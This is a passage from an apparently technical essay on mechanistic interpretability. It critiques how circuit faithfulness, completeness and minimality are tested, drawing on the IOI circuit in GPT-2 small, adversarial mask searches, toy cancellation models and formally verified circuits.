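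The matched pairs are a milder test, which makes the circuit's failures on them stronger evidence against it. The average divergence for IOI is a modest 0.59, but the worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above it. In one of the worst cases, the prompt describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at the house and Jacob giving a necklace to someone. The model's top prediction is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob", by a margin of 6.5 logits over its next prediction. The sentence doesn't look adversarial, and an average would have hidden the failure.

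uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may wake up in romantic contexts. When they grouped the results by object, these two did especially badly. It can't be the whole story, though, since four of the ten worst unmatched pairs, including the very worst, are about a basketball. The prompts also use only eight different objects. The greater-than circuit held up much better, and its worst unmatched cases have a plain explanation: the ordinary prompt has a late year, which leaves few valid answers, and the patch prompt has an early one, which allows nearly all of them.

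Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, the study doesn't optimize anything. It takes a large random sample and looks at the tail. This has an advantage over a greedy search, because one can calculate how much the sample guarantees. Sort n independent results from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p is the percentile of interest and ε is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true p-th percentile is

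P(X ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p.

With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence. The million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they aren't independent. The researchers cautiously count them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence. The guarantee covers the 99th percentile, not the maximum.

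The method keeps the completeness definition's K empty throughout and tests faithfulness prompt by prompt. It can reveal an omitted component that acts only on certain prompts, but not one like B2 in the toy model.

### Searching over masks

The other line of work comes from parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix of a network into a sum of much simpler matrices, called subcomponents, and uses these as its components instead of heads and MLPs. Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters at each input token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The subcomponents with g above zero are in effect a circuit for that token.

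To check these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may stay, go, or remain in part. The requirement is that the network's output should hardly change for any combination of values of r. There are infinitely many combinations, so this too calls for a search. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws r at random. Its successor, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adds an optimizer that adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

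They made the change because, when they trained decompositions on random masks alone, the optimizer could still find masks that left the output worse than random guessing. The new method trains against such masks from the start. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and got roughly 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average token needs 205. Under random masks, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training. Masks found by the optimizer do far more damage, and the damage depends on how long the optimizer runs.

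| Optimization steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing only "unimportant" subcomponents can leave the model far worse than one that guesses uniformly. The IOI circuit showed the same pattern, with random knockouts revealing little and a directed search finding a gap nearly as large as the whole effect. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely, though they didn't test it, that circuits from earlier mask-learning methods would survive this kind of search, since those methods test only the one mask they learned.

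K. Wang and colleagues remove parts of the circuit and either keep everything outside it or remove all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the whole circuit and use masks to vary what is outside it. Ignoring partial masks, they require F(S) to be close to F(M) for every set S that contains C. The two requirements detect different omissions. The toy circuit {A, B1} fails knockout completeness but passes the mask test, because adding B2 to it changes nothing. A circuit that omits a cancelling pair can pass knockout completeness, but it fails the mask test because a mask that keeps one component of the pair and drops the other changes the output. A search that covered both kinds of omission would have to vary the inside and the outside of the circuit together, which for the heads of GPT-2 small means 2¹⁴⁴ sets.

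### Can a search be too strong?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want their decomposition to withstand every possible mask. In many theoretical models of how networks store more circuits than they have neurons, the inactive circuits each add a little noise to the computation. The noise is harmless because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. With 10,000 contributions of size 1 and random signs, the total is typically around 100. But an optimizer choosing the mask can drop the negative contributions and push the total to about 5,000. This changes the output completely, even though no single component was doing anything an explanation should mention.

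To address this, they make the optimizer use the same values of r on every text in a batch when they evaluate the decomposition. Noise differs from text to text, so a mask tuned to the noise in one text should do little harm to the others, whereas a systematic flaw will show up in many. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand, but they suggest considering which knockouts someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model, and requiring robustness against those.

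I think the same defence, that odd mixtures of heads are not knockouts anyone cares about, works less well for the IOI circuit. Each K is fixed for all prompts and F is an average over them, so the greedy search was under much the same restriction that Bushnaq and colleagues impose on their optimizer. It chose from at most a few thousand candidates and needed only four to seven heads. A gap of 3.09 under those conditions looks more like the result of a systematic omission than of accumulated noise, though nobody has identified what the circuit omits.

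### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

A search that finds a knockout K exposing a gap proves the gap exists, because anyone can check that K, but a search that finds none may just have stopped too early. If Bushnaq and colleagues had stopped at 20 steps, they would have reported a divergence of 0.83 and a fairly robust decomposition.

More effort doesn't always help, because a greedy search may have no score differences to guide it. Suppose that three components, B1, B2 and B3, can each do the same half of the toy task, and the circuit is {A, B1, B2}. Removing any one component leaves the circuit and the model with equal scores, so every candidate in the first round has an incompleteness score of zero. The gap appears only when both B1 and B2 are removed. With three interchangeable components, the search will soon find this pair by chance. In a circuit with many interchangeable heads,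 it would have to remove nearly all of them before the incompleteness score rose above zero. The IOI circuit, with three name movers and eight backups, may well be such a case. Gradient-based searches have a similar weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues reuse one set of masks throughout training to save compute, but they warn that this could leave the optimizer stuck, so they reinitialize the masks for every evaluation.

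Some omissions also lie outside the space a search covers. Makou and colleagues point out that most studies claiming a circuit of edges test it by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, including those the circuit leaves out. An omitted connection between two heads in the circuit is then present in both C∖K and M∖K, so no choice of K will expose it.

A researcher who can't check every subset K can still bound most of the incompleteness scores by sampling at random. The percentile bound that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used for prompts would apply equally well to random choices of K. About a thousand draws, instead of ten, would bound the 99th percentile of the IOI circuit's incompleteness scores with 95% confidence. The remaining 1% would still contain about 670,000 subsets, and ruling out a gap among them would take an exhaustive check or a formal proof.

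## How is an unnecessary component detected?

A circuit can pass every completeness test by including the whole model, so researchers also need a way to find unnecessary components. The obvious test is to knock out one component of the circuit and see whether performance drops. In the toy circuit {A, B1, B2}, this test makes both B1 and B2 look unnecessary because each compensates for the loss of the other, but removing both would halve the score.

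Retesting after each removal avoids that mistake. Once B1 is gone, removing B2 lowers performance by 0.5, so B2 stays. But which of the two stays depends on the order in which the researcher tests them, and the remaining circuit fails knockout completeness either way.

In larger models, removing components one at a time can miss nearly all of their effect. Gao and Gao measured performance on their labelling task by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Llama-3.2-3B, they knocked out 288 heads one at a time. No single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. They then took the 24 heads whose removal had raised the margin most, which they call brakes, and knocked them all out together on fresh prompts. The margin rose by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Keeping only the heads with a clear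 individual effect would therefore have missed the brakes.

### The minimality score

Wang and colleagues deal with this by testing a component after other parts of the circuit have gone. For a component v and a set K of other components in the circuit C, the minimality score is

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

To test a component v, the researcher knocks out a set K of other components in the circuit and measures performance, then knocks out v as well and measures again. The component is unnecessary if no choice of K produces a large change in performance between the two measurements, and a circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components.

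For B1, a suitable K is {B2}. The circuit scores 1 without B2 and 0.5 when B1 is removed as well, so B1's minimality score is 0.5. By symmetry, B2 also scores 0.5 with K = {B1}. A scores 0.5 even with K empty. A component U that did nothing would score 0 for every K.

The running text of the paper misprints this formula. It compares F(C∖{v}), the score without v, with F(C∖K), the score without K. Taken literally, this would let any component pass the test. For example, if the toy circuit also includes the useless U and K is {A}, the circuit scores 1 without U and 0.5 without A, so U would get 0.5 only because A matters. The caption of the results figure has the correct formula, and the scores in the paper's appendix follow it.

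A single good K is enough to keep a component in the minimality test, whereas a single bad K refutes a claim of completeness. A weak search for K therefore makes a circuit look more complete than it is and its components look less necessary than they are. Gao and Gao acknowledge that Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker than single removal and that they have not run it on their own heads, so the heads' small individual effects don't show that any of them would fail it.

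### The scores of the IOI heads

For each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the other 25 can form about 34 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues chose K by hand, usually taking the other heads in the same class. These are some of their results, with each score given as a percentage of the full model's score of 3.56.

| Head | Class | K | F without K | F without K and the head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
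| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | The other negative head | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 5.9 | Induction | Both negative heads | 4.07 | 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |
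| 11.9 | Backup name mover | All other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 7.9 is a straightforward case. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit still scores the right name 0.92 higher than the wrong one. Removing 7.9 as well eliminates most of that gap.

Removing head 10.7 improves performance from 3.13 to 4.07, but the formula takes the absolute value, so the head still counts as necessary. This makes sense because a circuit is supposed to describe what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer. Without its two negative heads, this circuit would score higher than the full model's 3.56. A high minimality score therefore doesn't show that a component helps with the task.

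Head 9.6 is a stranger case because it is a name mover and should raise the logit of the right answer. Yet once the other two name movers are gone, removing 9.6 as well improves the circuit's performance by 0.20. Wang and colleagues found that the negative heads have a weaker effect once the name movers are gone, which might explain the improvement. The change counts in favour of keeping 9.6, whatever its cause.

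The full table's row for head 9.9 doesn't fit the rest of the paper. K is empty for this head, so the score before removal should be F(C), the score of the intact circuit. The table gives 2.62, but the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. If 2.62 is right, the circuit achieves 74% of the model's performance, not 87%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is larger than the minimality scores of 15 of the 26 heads. An error common to all the measurements would cancel when one is subtracted from another, but the smallest scores still deserve some caution.

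### What does a bar of 1% exclude?

Wang and colleagues conclude that every head has a nontrivial impact, of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is about 0.036, and heads 9.0 and 11.9 exceed it with 0.04 each. A change of that size shifts the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 4%. Even this small effect was measured in a circuit that had lost nearly all the heads that write names and had only an eighth of the model's performance left.

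A threshold this low excludes components whose output never reaches the answer, and perhaps few others. All heads write to the same residual stream, so averaging the output of almost any of them could change the logits slightly. The paper doesn't report adding a head from outside the circuit and scoring it the same way, which would be the obvious comparison. On the published scores, a 5% threshold would exclude five heads, all of them backups, and a 10% threshold would exclude eleven, including two of the three name movers. Choosing the threshold is partly a statistical question, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* addresses.

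A low threshold is easier to pass when K can be chosen freely. For two of the four induction heads, K is the rest of their class. For the other two, 5.8 and 5.9, Wang and colleagues used the negative heads, which have no known part in detecting the repeated name. They mention that some heads needed a more careful choice of K, but they don't report how these two scored with their own class. The definition permits this because it requires a high enough score for only one K. But taking the highest score from many attempts also favors scores inflated by measurement error. Suppose a useless component had a true score of 0 for every K, with a random error of typical size 0.01. The largest of a thousand independent scores would then be about 0.034, just below the threshold. The sets in the paper are simple, and nothing suggests that the researchers tried thousands. An automated search through the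 34 million possible sets would need a much higher threshold.

The order of testing matters as well. Wang and colleagues tested the three name movers and six of the eight backups as a queue, with K for each head consisting of all the heads before it. The circuit's score went from 2.62 through

2.26, 1.91, 2.11, 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81,

and each head's minimality score is the size of the step at which it left. A different order would divide the same total drop differently. Head 10.1 got 0.12 as the seventh to go, but nobody knows what it would have got as the first.

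The minimality result is weakest for the eight backups. Wang and colleagues chose them with a cutoff that they describe as arbitrary, and they say the exact choice doesn't significantly change how the circuit behaves. This makes it hard to argue that each of the eight is necessary in any strong sense.

### Two components that cancel

Even with a high bar and an honest choice of K, a minimal circuit can contain components that do nothing useful. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin show this in their forum post with another toy model, which adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the whole task by itself. The other two output the constants +1 and −1, which cancel when both are present. Removing only one of them makes the sum wrong, and the model fails.

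| Components left in place | F |
|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the whole model) | 1 |
| A and +1 | 0 |
| A and −1 | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| Any set without A | 0 |

When the circuit is the whole model, removing any one of its three components lowers the score from 1 to 0, so all three get the highest possible minimality score, even with K empty. The whole model is also always faithful and complete. But {A}, which has only a third of the components, is faithful, complete and minimal too.

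Here, +1 and −1 each look necessary, although the circuit works without the pair. This is the reverse of the problem with B1 and B2, which each look unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them. Choosing K more carefully doesn't help. With K = {−1}, the circuit scores 0 before +1 is removed and 1 afterwards. The second score matches the intact circuit's, which shows that the pair can be removed. But the minimality score compares it with the damaged circuit's score of 0, and the difference of 1 counts as evidence for keeping +1.

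Uit de Bos and Arcuschin's proposed remedy is to score every subset of the circuit instead of single components. Removing the pair {+1, −1} from the intact circuit changes nothing, which shows that both components are unnecessary. This method requires another search through an exponential number of sets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar three-component circuit, in which removing any single component breaks faithfulness but removing one particular pair does not. The paper also distinguishes several grades of minimality.

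The example assumes zero knockouts. A mean knockout replaces a constant with the same constant, so neither +1 nor −1 would have any effect, and both would correctly fail. The problem returns if the two outputs vary from prompt to prompt and cancel each time, because averaging one of them leaves the variation in the other. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin also consider a pair that cancels imperfectly and adds a little noise. All three components still pass, although A would do the task better alone. (They call {A} more faithful in that case, but faithfulness is closeness to the model, noise included, so the whole model still has a perfect score.)

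The pair also causes a problem for the smaller circuit {A, +1}, which passes the minimality test even though it scores 0 on the task and is neither faithful nor complete. Removing +1 raises the score from 0 to 1, and with K = {+1}, removing A lowers it from 1 to 0. So +1 gets the highest possible minimality score because its presence reduces the circuit's task score to 0. Removing +1 despite its minimality score leaves {A}, which is complete.

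The IOI circuit is a somewhat similar case. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but removing 13 of them at once leaves the naive circuit and reduces the faithfulness gap from 0.46 to 0.1. The 13 include both negative heads, which lower the score, and eight backups, most of which can raise it, so their effects plausibly offset one another. They aren't useless in the way that +1 and −1 are, because the naive circuit breaks much more easily under further knockouts. But a circuit can pass the minimality test even when half of its components could be removed without making it less faithful. Passing means that each component matters in some context, but it isn't evidence that the circuit is as small as it could be.

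### The result depends on how the model is divided

Suppose a researcher treats +1 and −1 as one component, O, which always outputs 0. The model still computes the same thing, but the circuit {A, O} is no longer minimal, because removing O doesn't change the circuit's output, whether or not A is present. Splitting O back into its two parts makes the circuit minimal again.

Here, the finer division makes a useless piece harder to detect by splitting it into halves that can't be removed separately. A finer division should instead make it easier to find things to remove, since the researcher can cut out smaller pieces.

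Uit de Bos and Arcuschin also try a division with an extra component Σ, which adds +1 and −1 before the model adds the result to A. They argue that Σ has a low minimality score, since removing it only removes a pair that cancels. Their text then calls the full circuit minimal, apparently a slip for "not minimal". The argument holds for single removals, but not for the criterion they are criticizing. If K = {−1} is removed, Σ passes on an uncancelled +1 and the model scores 0. Removing Σ as well returns the score to 1. Σ therefore gets a minimality score of 1, and the full circuit counts as minimal even though it contains three components it doesn't need.

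Researchers can also divide a real network into components of different sizes. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover head, a negative head and four backup heads. A researcher can score each head separately or score the whole attention layer, which combines the heads' opposing effects into a single score. A minimality result therefore applies to one particular computation graph and may not hold for a graph of the same model with larger or smaller components.

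### What later studies measure instead

Many later papers keep the word "minimality" but drop the search over K. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) goes back to removing one component at a time. It studies a transformer for symbolic regression, which reads numerical data and writes a formula that fits. The paper counts a circuit as faithful if its performance is within 0.1 of the full model's, and as minimal if removing any one component breaks faithfulness by leaving performance at least 0.1 away.

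By this standard, {A, B1, B2} isn't minimal and {A, B1} is, so the test favours the circuit without the backup. The test also measures the drop from the full model rather than from the circuit, so if a circuit is already 0.09 below the model, a component that contributes only 0.01 will pass.

Of their 28 circuits, 13 met all three of their criteria. They leave minimality out of the results table because their method enforces it: after an evolutionary search over all components at once, they remove components one by one wherever performance allows. The circuits still contain 40% to 78% of the components. For comparison, van Breda and Acar also started from the full model and removed components one at a time, sweeping back and forth through the layers until they could remove no more. This produced larger circuits overall. They attribute this to early removals, which can force the search to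 keep components it could otherwise have dropped. So even in a trained network, a circuit from which no single component can be removed may be larger than another circuit for the same behaviour.

Other studies use the size of the circuit. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) describes a minimal circuit as one without irrelevant nodes, but formally defines it as the candidate with the fewest nodes. This definition ranks whole circuits without testing individual components. A useless component can remain if every candidate contains it, and a backup component adds to the node count just as a useless one does.

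Makou and colleagues balance faithfulness against the fraction of the graph's edges that a circuit keeps. This fraction depends heavily on the size of the graph. Their selected circuit for Pythia-1B has about 940 edges, against roughly 3,500 for Pythia-410M, but it keeps a larger fraction of its graph (9.4% against 4.3%) because the 1B model has fewer layers and heads, and so a much smaller graph. Moving the pruning threshold one step up or down also changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three.

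An edge count is also misleading if the faithfulness test runs more edges than the researcher counted. This can happen when the test keeps all the selected components' outgoing connections, a common practice that Makou and colleagues found can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even when edges are counted fairly and in the same graph, how two circuits compare in size depends on how faithful they have to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one, which was trained on inputs altered to mislead it. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit has fewer edges. At 80% and 85%, the two are level. At 90%, the standard model's circuit has 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model's has 1,000. At 95%, the standard model's circuit has 16,000,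 about half of all the edges in the graph, and the other has 2,000.

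## What counts as the smallest circuit, and can it be found?

Once researchers fix a computation graph, a replacement value and a faithfulness threshold, every circuit either is faithful or isn't. Even then, "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, each stricter than the one before:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness.
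- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks faithfulness.
- It is subset-minimal if no smaller circuit inside it is faithful, however many components one removes.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components. This is the smallest faithful circuit.

Van Breda and Acar's test, which removes one component at a time, checks for local minimality. Wang and colleagues' minimality score matches none of the four, because it can count a component as necessary based on its effect after other components are removed.

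### Six components and an XOR

Hadad and co-authors illustrate the four notions with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model combines the outputs of six components by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of those outputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ |
| v4 and v5 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v6 | 0 |

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the model outputs x₂. A knocked-out component contributes 0. A circuit is faithful only if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

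In the example, the circuit {v1} is cardinally minimal because it outputs x₂ by itself. The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because its two components together give x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither gives x₂ alone. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both v2 and v3 leaves {v1}, which is faithful.

The paper gives {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but its appendix wrongly claims that the circuit is minimal in no stricter sense. Removing any one of the five components changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. A circuit that is only quasi-minimal, such as the whole model, must contain v6, the only component that can always be removed by itself without changing the output.

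The model is small enough to count every faithful circuit. If v1 is in the circuit, v2 and v3 must be both in or both out, and the same holds for v4 and v5. If v1 is out, the circuit must include exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5. Each case allows four combinations, and v6 can be in or out, so 16 of the 64 subsets are faithful circuits.

| Notion | Circuits that qualify | Which |
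|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All the faithful ones |
| Locally minimal | 8 | Those without v6 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v1}, {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | {v1} |

So subset-minimality doesn't identify a unique circuit. The five circuits also support different explanations. v1 copies x₂, while the other four compute x₁ twice and cancel it. Cardinal minimality gives a unique answer here, but not always. In the model with A, B1 and B2, {A, B1} and {A, B2} tie for smallest.

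Knockout completeness doesn't settle the choice either, because all 16 faithful circuits pass perfectly. Knocking out a set K of a circuit's components XORs the same value into the circuit's output and the model's, so outputs that agreed before still agree afterwards. The 16 include {v1} and {v2, v4}, which have no component in common. Both also pass the complement test, since removing either circuit leaves a model that always outputs 0.

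### Searching by removal

The simplest way to look for a small circuit is to start with the whole model and remove components as long as the rest stays faithful. The computing time depends mainly on the number of faithfulness checks, since each one requires running the circuit on many inputs or, in the strictest version, proving that it is faithful.

A binary search puts the components in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, the search removes more components, and if not, it removes fewer. It halves the range each time and stops where removing the next component would break faithfulness, so the resulting circuit is quasi-minimal.

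A greedy pass goes through the components one by one and removes each if the circuit stays faithful without it. ACDC works roughly like this. One pass can leave a component that has become removable. Suppose D adds an error to the model's output, and R, in a later layer, reads D's output and cancels the error. Searches usually start near the model's output, so the pass tests R first and keeps it, because without R the error would remain. It then removes D. R now has nothing to cancel and could be removed too, but the pass doesn't test it again.

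Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed also eliminates R and leaves a locally minimal circuit. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the graph, as can be seen in the figures for GPT-2 small.

| Search | Checks for n components | 156 nodes | 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | 8 | 15 |
| One greedy pass | n | 156 | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 12,246 | About 528 million |

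More checks don't always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR model, a greedy pass in any order removes v6 and keeps the other five components, and further passes change nothing. A binary search that starts from v6 reaches {v1, v2, v3} in only two checks, because it removes v4 and v5 together and never tests the half-cancelled state with only one of them removed. If the search starts from v1, it returns the whole model.

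Hadad and colleagues prove that none of these searches reliably reaches a subset-minimal circuit. Their counterexample, like the toy model with +1 and −1, contains a cancelling pair. Three components P, Q and S each pass on a number x between 0 and 1, and the model outputs P − Q + S, which is x. The greedy searches stop immediately and keep all three, although S alone gives the same output. With a hundred cancelling pairs, they keep 201 components where one is enough. Because more pairs can always be added, a locally minimal circuit can be larger than the smallest one by any factor.

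### When one greedy pass is enough

Greedy removal fails in these examples because some components reduce faithfulness unless another component offsets them. If this never happens, faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that any circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

Under monotonicity, one greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it returned C, but a smaller circuit C′ inside C was also faithful. Then some component c is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, everything in C′ was still in place, so the circuit without c contained C′ and was faithful by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed c, so c could not be in C. The same reasoning shows that every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal, so further passes would remove nothing more.

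Backups are compatible with monotonicity. In the model with A, B1 and B2, {A, B1} stays faithful when B2 is added. Monotonicity fails when components cancel, as in the example where {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} isn't. GPT-2 small also seems to violate monotonicity, since the naive IOI circuit is more faithful than the full circuit that contains it. If the tolerance falls between the two circuits' faithfulness gaps, the smaller circuit counts as faithful and the larger one doesn't.

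Hadad and his co-authors try to get monotonicity from the test instead of from the network. Their test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in some region, while the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in a second region that includes the first. If a circuit passes, it should still pass after another component is added, because that component then takes its value for the current input, which the test has already covered as one of the possible replacements.

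This argument needs a further condition, which the paper calls closure under concatenation. If one input gives some components certain values, and another input gives other components certain values, a single input must produce both sets of values. The model P − Q + S violates this condition because P and Q, which cancel each other, always have equal values. The circuit {S} passes the test, since replacing P and Q with their values for another input x′ gives x′ − x′ + x = x. Adding P to the circuit gives x − x′ + x, which is wrong unless x′ = x.

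Taken literally, the condition also fails for almost any network with several layers of components. The values in one layer determine those in the next, so a researcher can't combine them freely unless the later layer is constant over the whole region. Hadad and his co-authors don't report checking the condition in their experiments. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity, their test might still be monotonic for a particular network, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

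### Blocking sets

Monotonicity also offers a way to find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit among those that remain. In the model with A, B1 and B2, the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B1, B2}.

Under monotonicity, we can identify a blocking set B with a single test of whether the whole model M remains faithful after B is removed. If M∖B is not faithful, no circuit within it is faithful either, because adding components to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful. Every faithful circuit therefore shares at least one component with B.

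If a circuit passes the complement test, meaning that removing it breaks the task, then under monotonicity every other faithful circuit must share at least one component with it. They may share only one, so this is compatible with the low-overlap circuits that researchers have found in language models. Without monotonicity, a faithful circuit may not overlap with it at all. For example, removing v1 breaks the XOR model, but {v2, v4} is faithful and doesn't contain v1.

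The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set. If the blocking sets are {A} and {B1, B2}, the smallest faithful circuits are {A, B1} and {A, B2}. Conversely, the smallest blocking set, {A}, is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every faithful circuit.

Hadad and his co-authors turn this into a search.

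1. Remove every single component in turn, then every pair, then every triple, and record the sets whose removal breaks faithfulness. Skip any set that contains one already recorded.
2. After each size, compute a minimum hitting set of everything recorded so far.
3. If the hitting set is faithful, stop. It is a smallest faithful circuit.
4. If it isn't, go on to larger sets. The hitting set's size is still a lower bound, because every faithful circuit has to hit all the recorded sets.

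In the toy model, removing single components reveals only {A}, so the first hitting set is {A}. This set isn't faithful, but it gives a lower bound of one component on the size of the smallest circuit. Removing pairs then reveals {B1, B2}, so the next hitting set is {A, B1} or {A, B2}, both of which are correct.

The method fails badly when faithfulness isn't monotonic. In the XOR model, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the output, so the search records each one as a blocking set. Their hitting set is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which is faithful, so the search stops and returns it as a smallest circuit, even though a single component is enough. The error comes from the shortcut of testing each component by removing it from the whole model. By the strict definition, v2 alone isn't a blocking set, because {v1} still works without it.

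### Proving faithfulness instead of sampling it

Most faithfulness tests run the circuit on a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures like those uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. Hadad and co-authors instead use neural network verification, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and computes bounds for each.

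The model and the circuit run side by side as one combined network, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance. In the first experiment, the input region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of an original image by at most a small ε, and zeros replace the components outside the circuit. Each circuit has to work only for three images of the same class and the images near them, which is a much narrower task than IOI.

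They ran a greedy pass on four small vision networks, once checking each removal only on the original images and once requiring a proof for each removal. They then used the verifier to check how many of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network's task | Components | Size, sampled | Size, proven | Sampled circuits that held up | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
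| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits all withstand the changes to the images because the search built them to. It is more informative that the sampled circuits often fail, even though they were only slightly smaller than the proven ones and the changes were nearly invisible. Sampling took about 0.3 seconds at most, and a proof took thousands of times as long.

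The size of a proven circuit also depends on the range of inputs the proof covers. For the digit network, increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. The share of sampled circuits that remained valid fell from 46% to zero. A claim about the smallest circuit therefore needs to specify the range of inputs, along with the threshold and the graph.

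The second experiment kept the image fixed and varied the replacement values. Components outside the circuit could take any values they would have on some nearby image. Among the digit circuits, 58% of those found with zero knockouts and 56% of those found with mean knockouts stayed within the tolerance. All of the proven circuits did, and they were also smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero knockouts and 19.2 for mean knockouts.

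This test is less strict in one important way, though it looks stricter and produces smaller circuits. A knockout should remove information about the task, but values from a nearly identical image keep almost all of it. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every component would keep its normal value, and even the empty circuit would pass. The digit circuits show this tendency, needing only 11.3 neurons for the smallest region and 23.2 for the largest. A circuit that passes this test withstands small disturbances elsewhere in the network, but it might be unable to do the task alone.

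### How tight was the lower bound?

The researchers ran the blocking-set search on 50 individual images of digits and required proofs over both the inputs and the replacement values. They checked only sets of at most three of the 34 neurons, which is up to 6,579 sets per image, and divided the checks among 14 parallel workers.

No circuit from the greedy pass was smaller than the lower bound. In some runs the greedy circuit matched the bound exactly, and some hitting sets were themselves faithful. The binary search finished first but produced larger circuits, while the blocking-set search was slowest. The researchers excluded one image that gave an empty circuit. The model's output barely changed across the region for that image, so every component could be removed.

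If the test is monotonic, a greedy circuit that matches the bound is a smallest faithful circuit, which is a much stronger guarantee than other circuit studies provide. But the match isn't evidence of monotonicity. In the XOR model, the greedy circuit has five components and matches the supposed lower bound, yet a smaller faithful circuit exists. A better check of monotonicity would be to add random components to the certified circuits and see whether they always stay faithful.

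### How hard is the problem in general?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask which of these searches an algorithm could do quickly. They study multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as components and zeros as replacement values for most of the problems. A circuit must reproduce the model's output exactly, either on one given input or on every possible input.

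Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

| Problem | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
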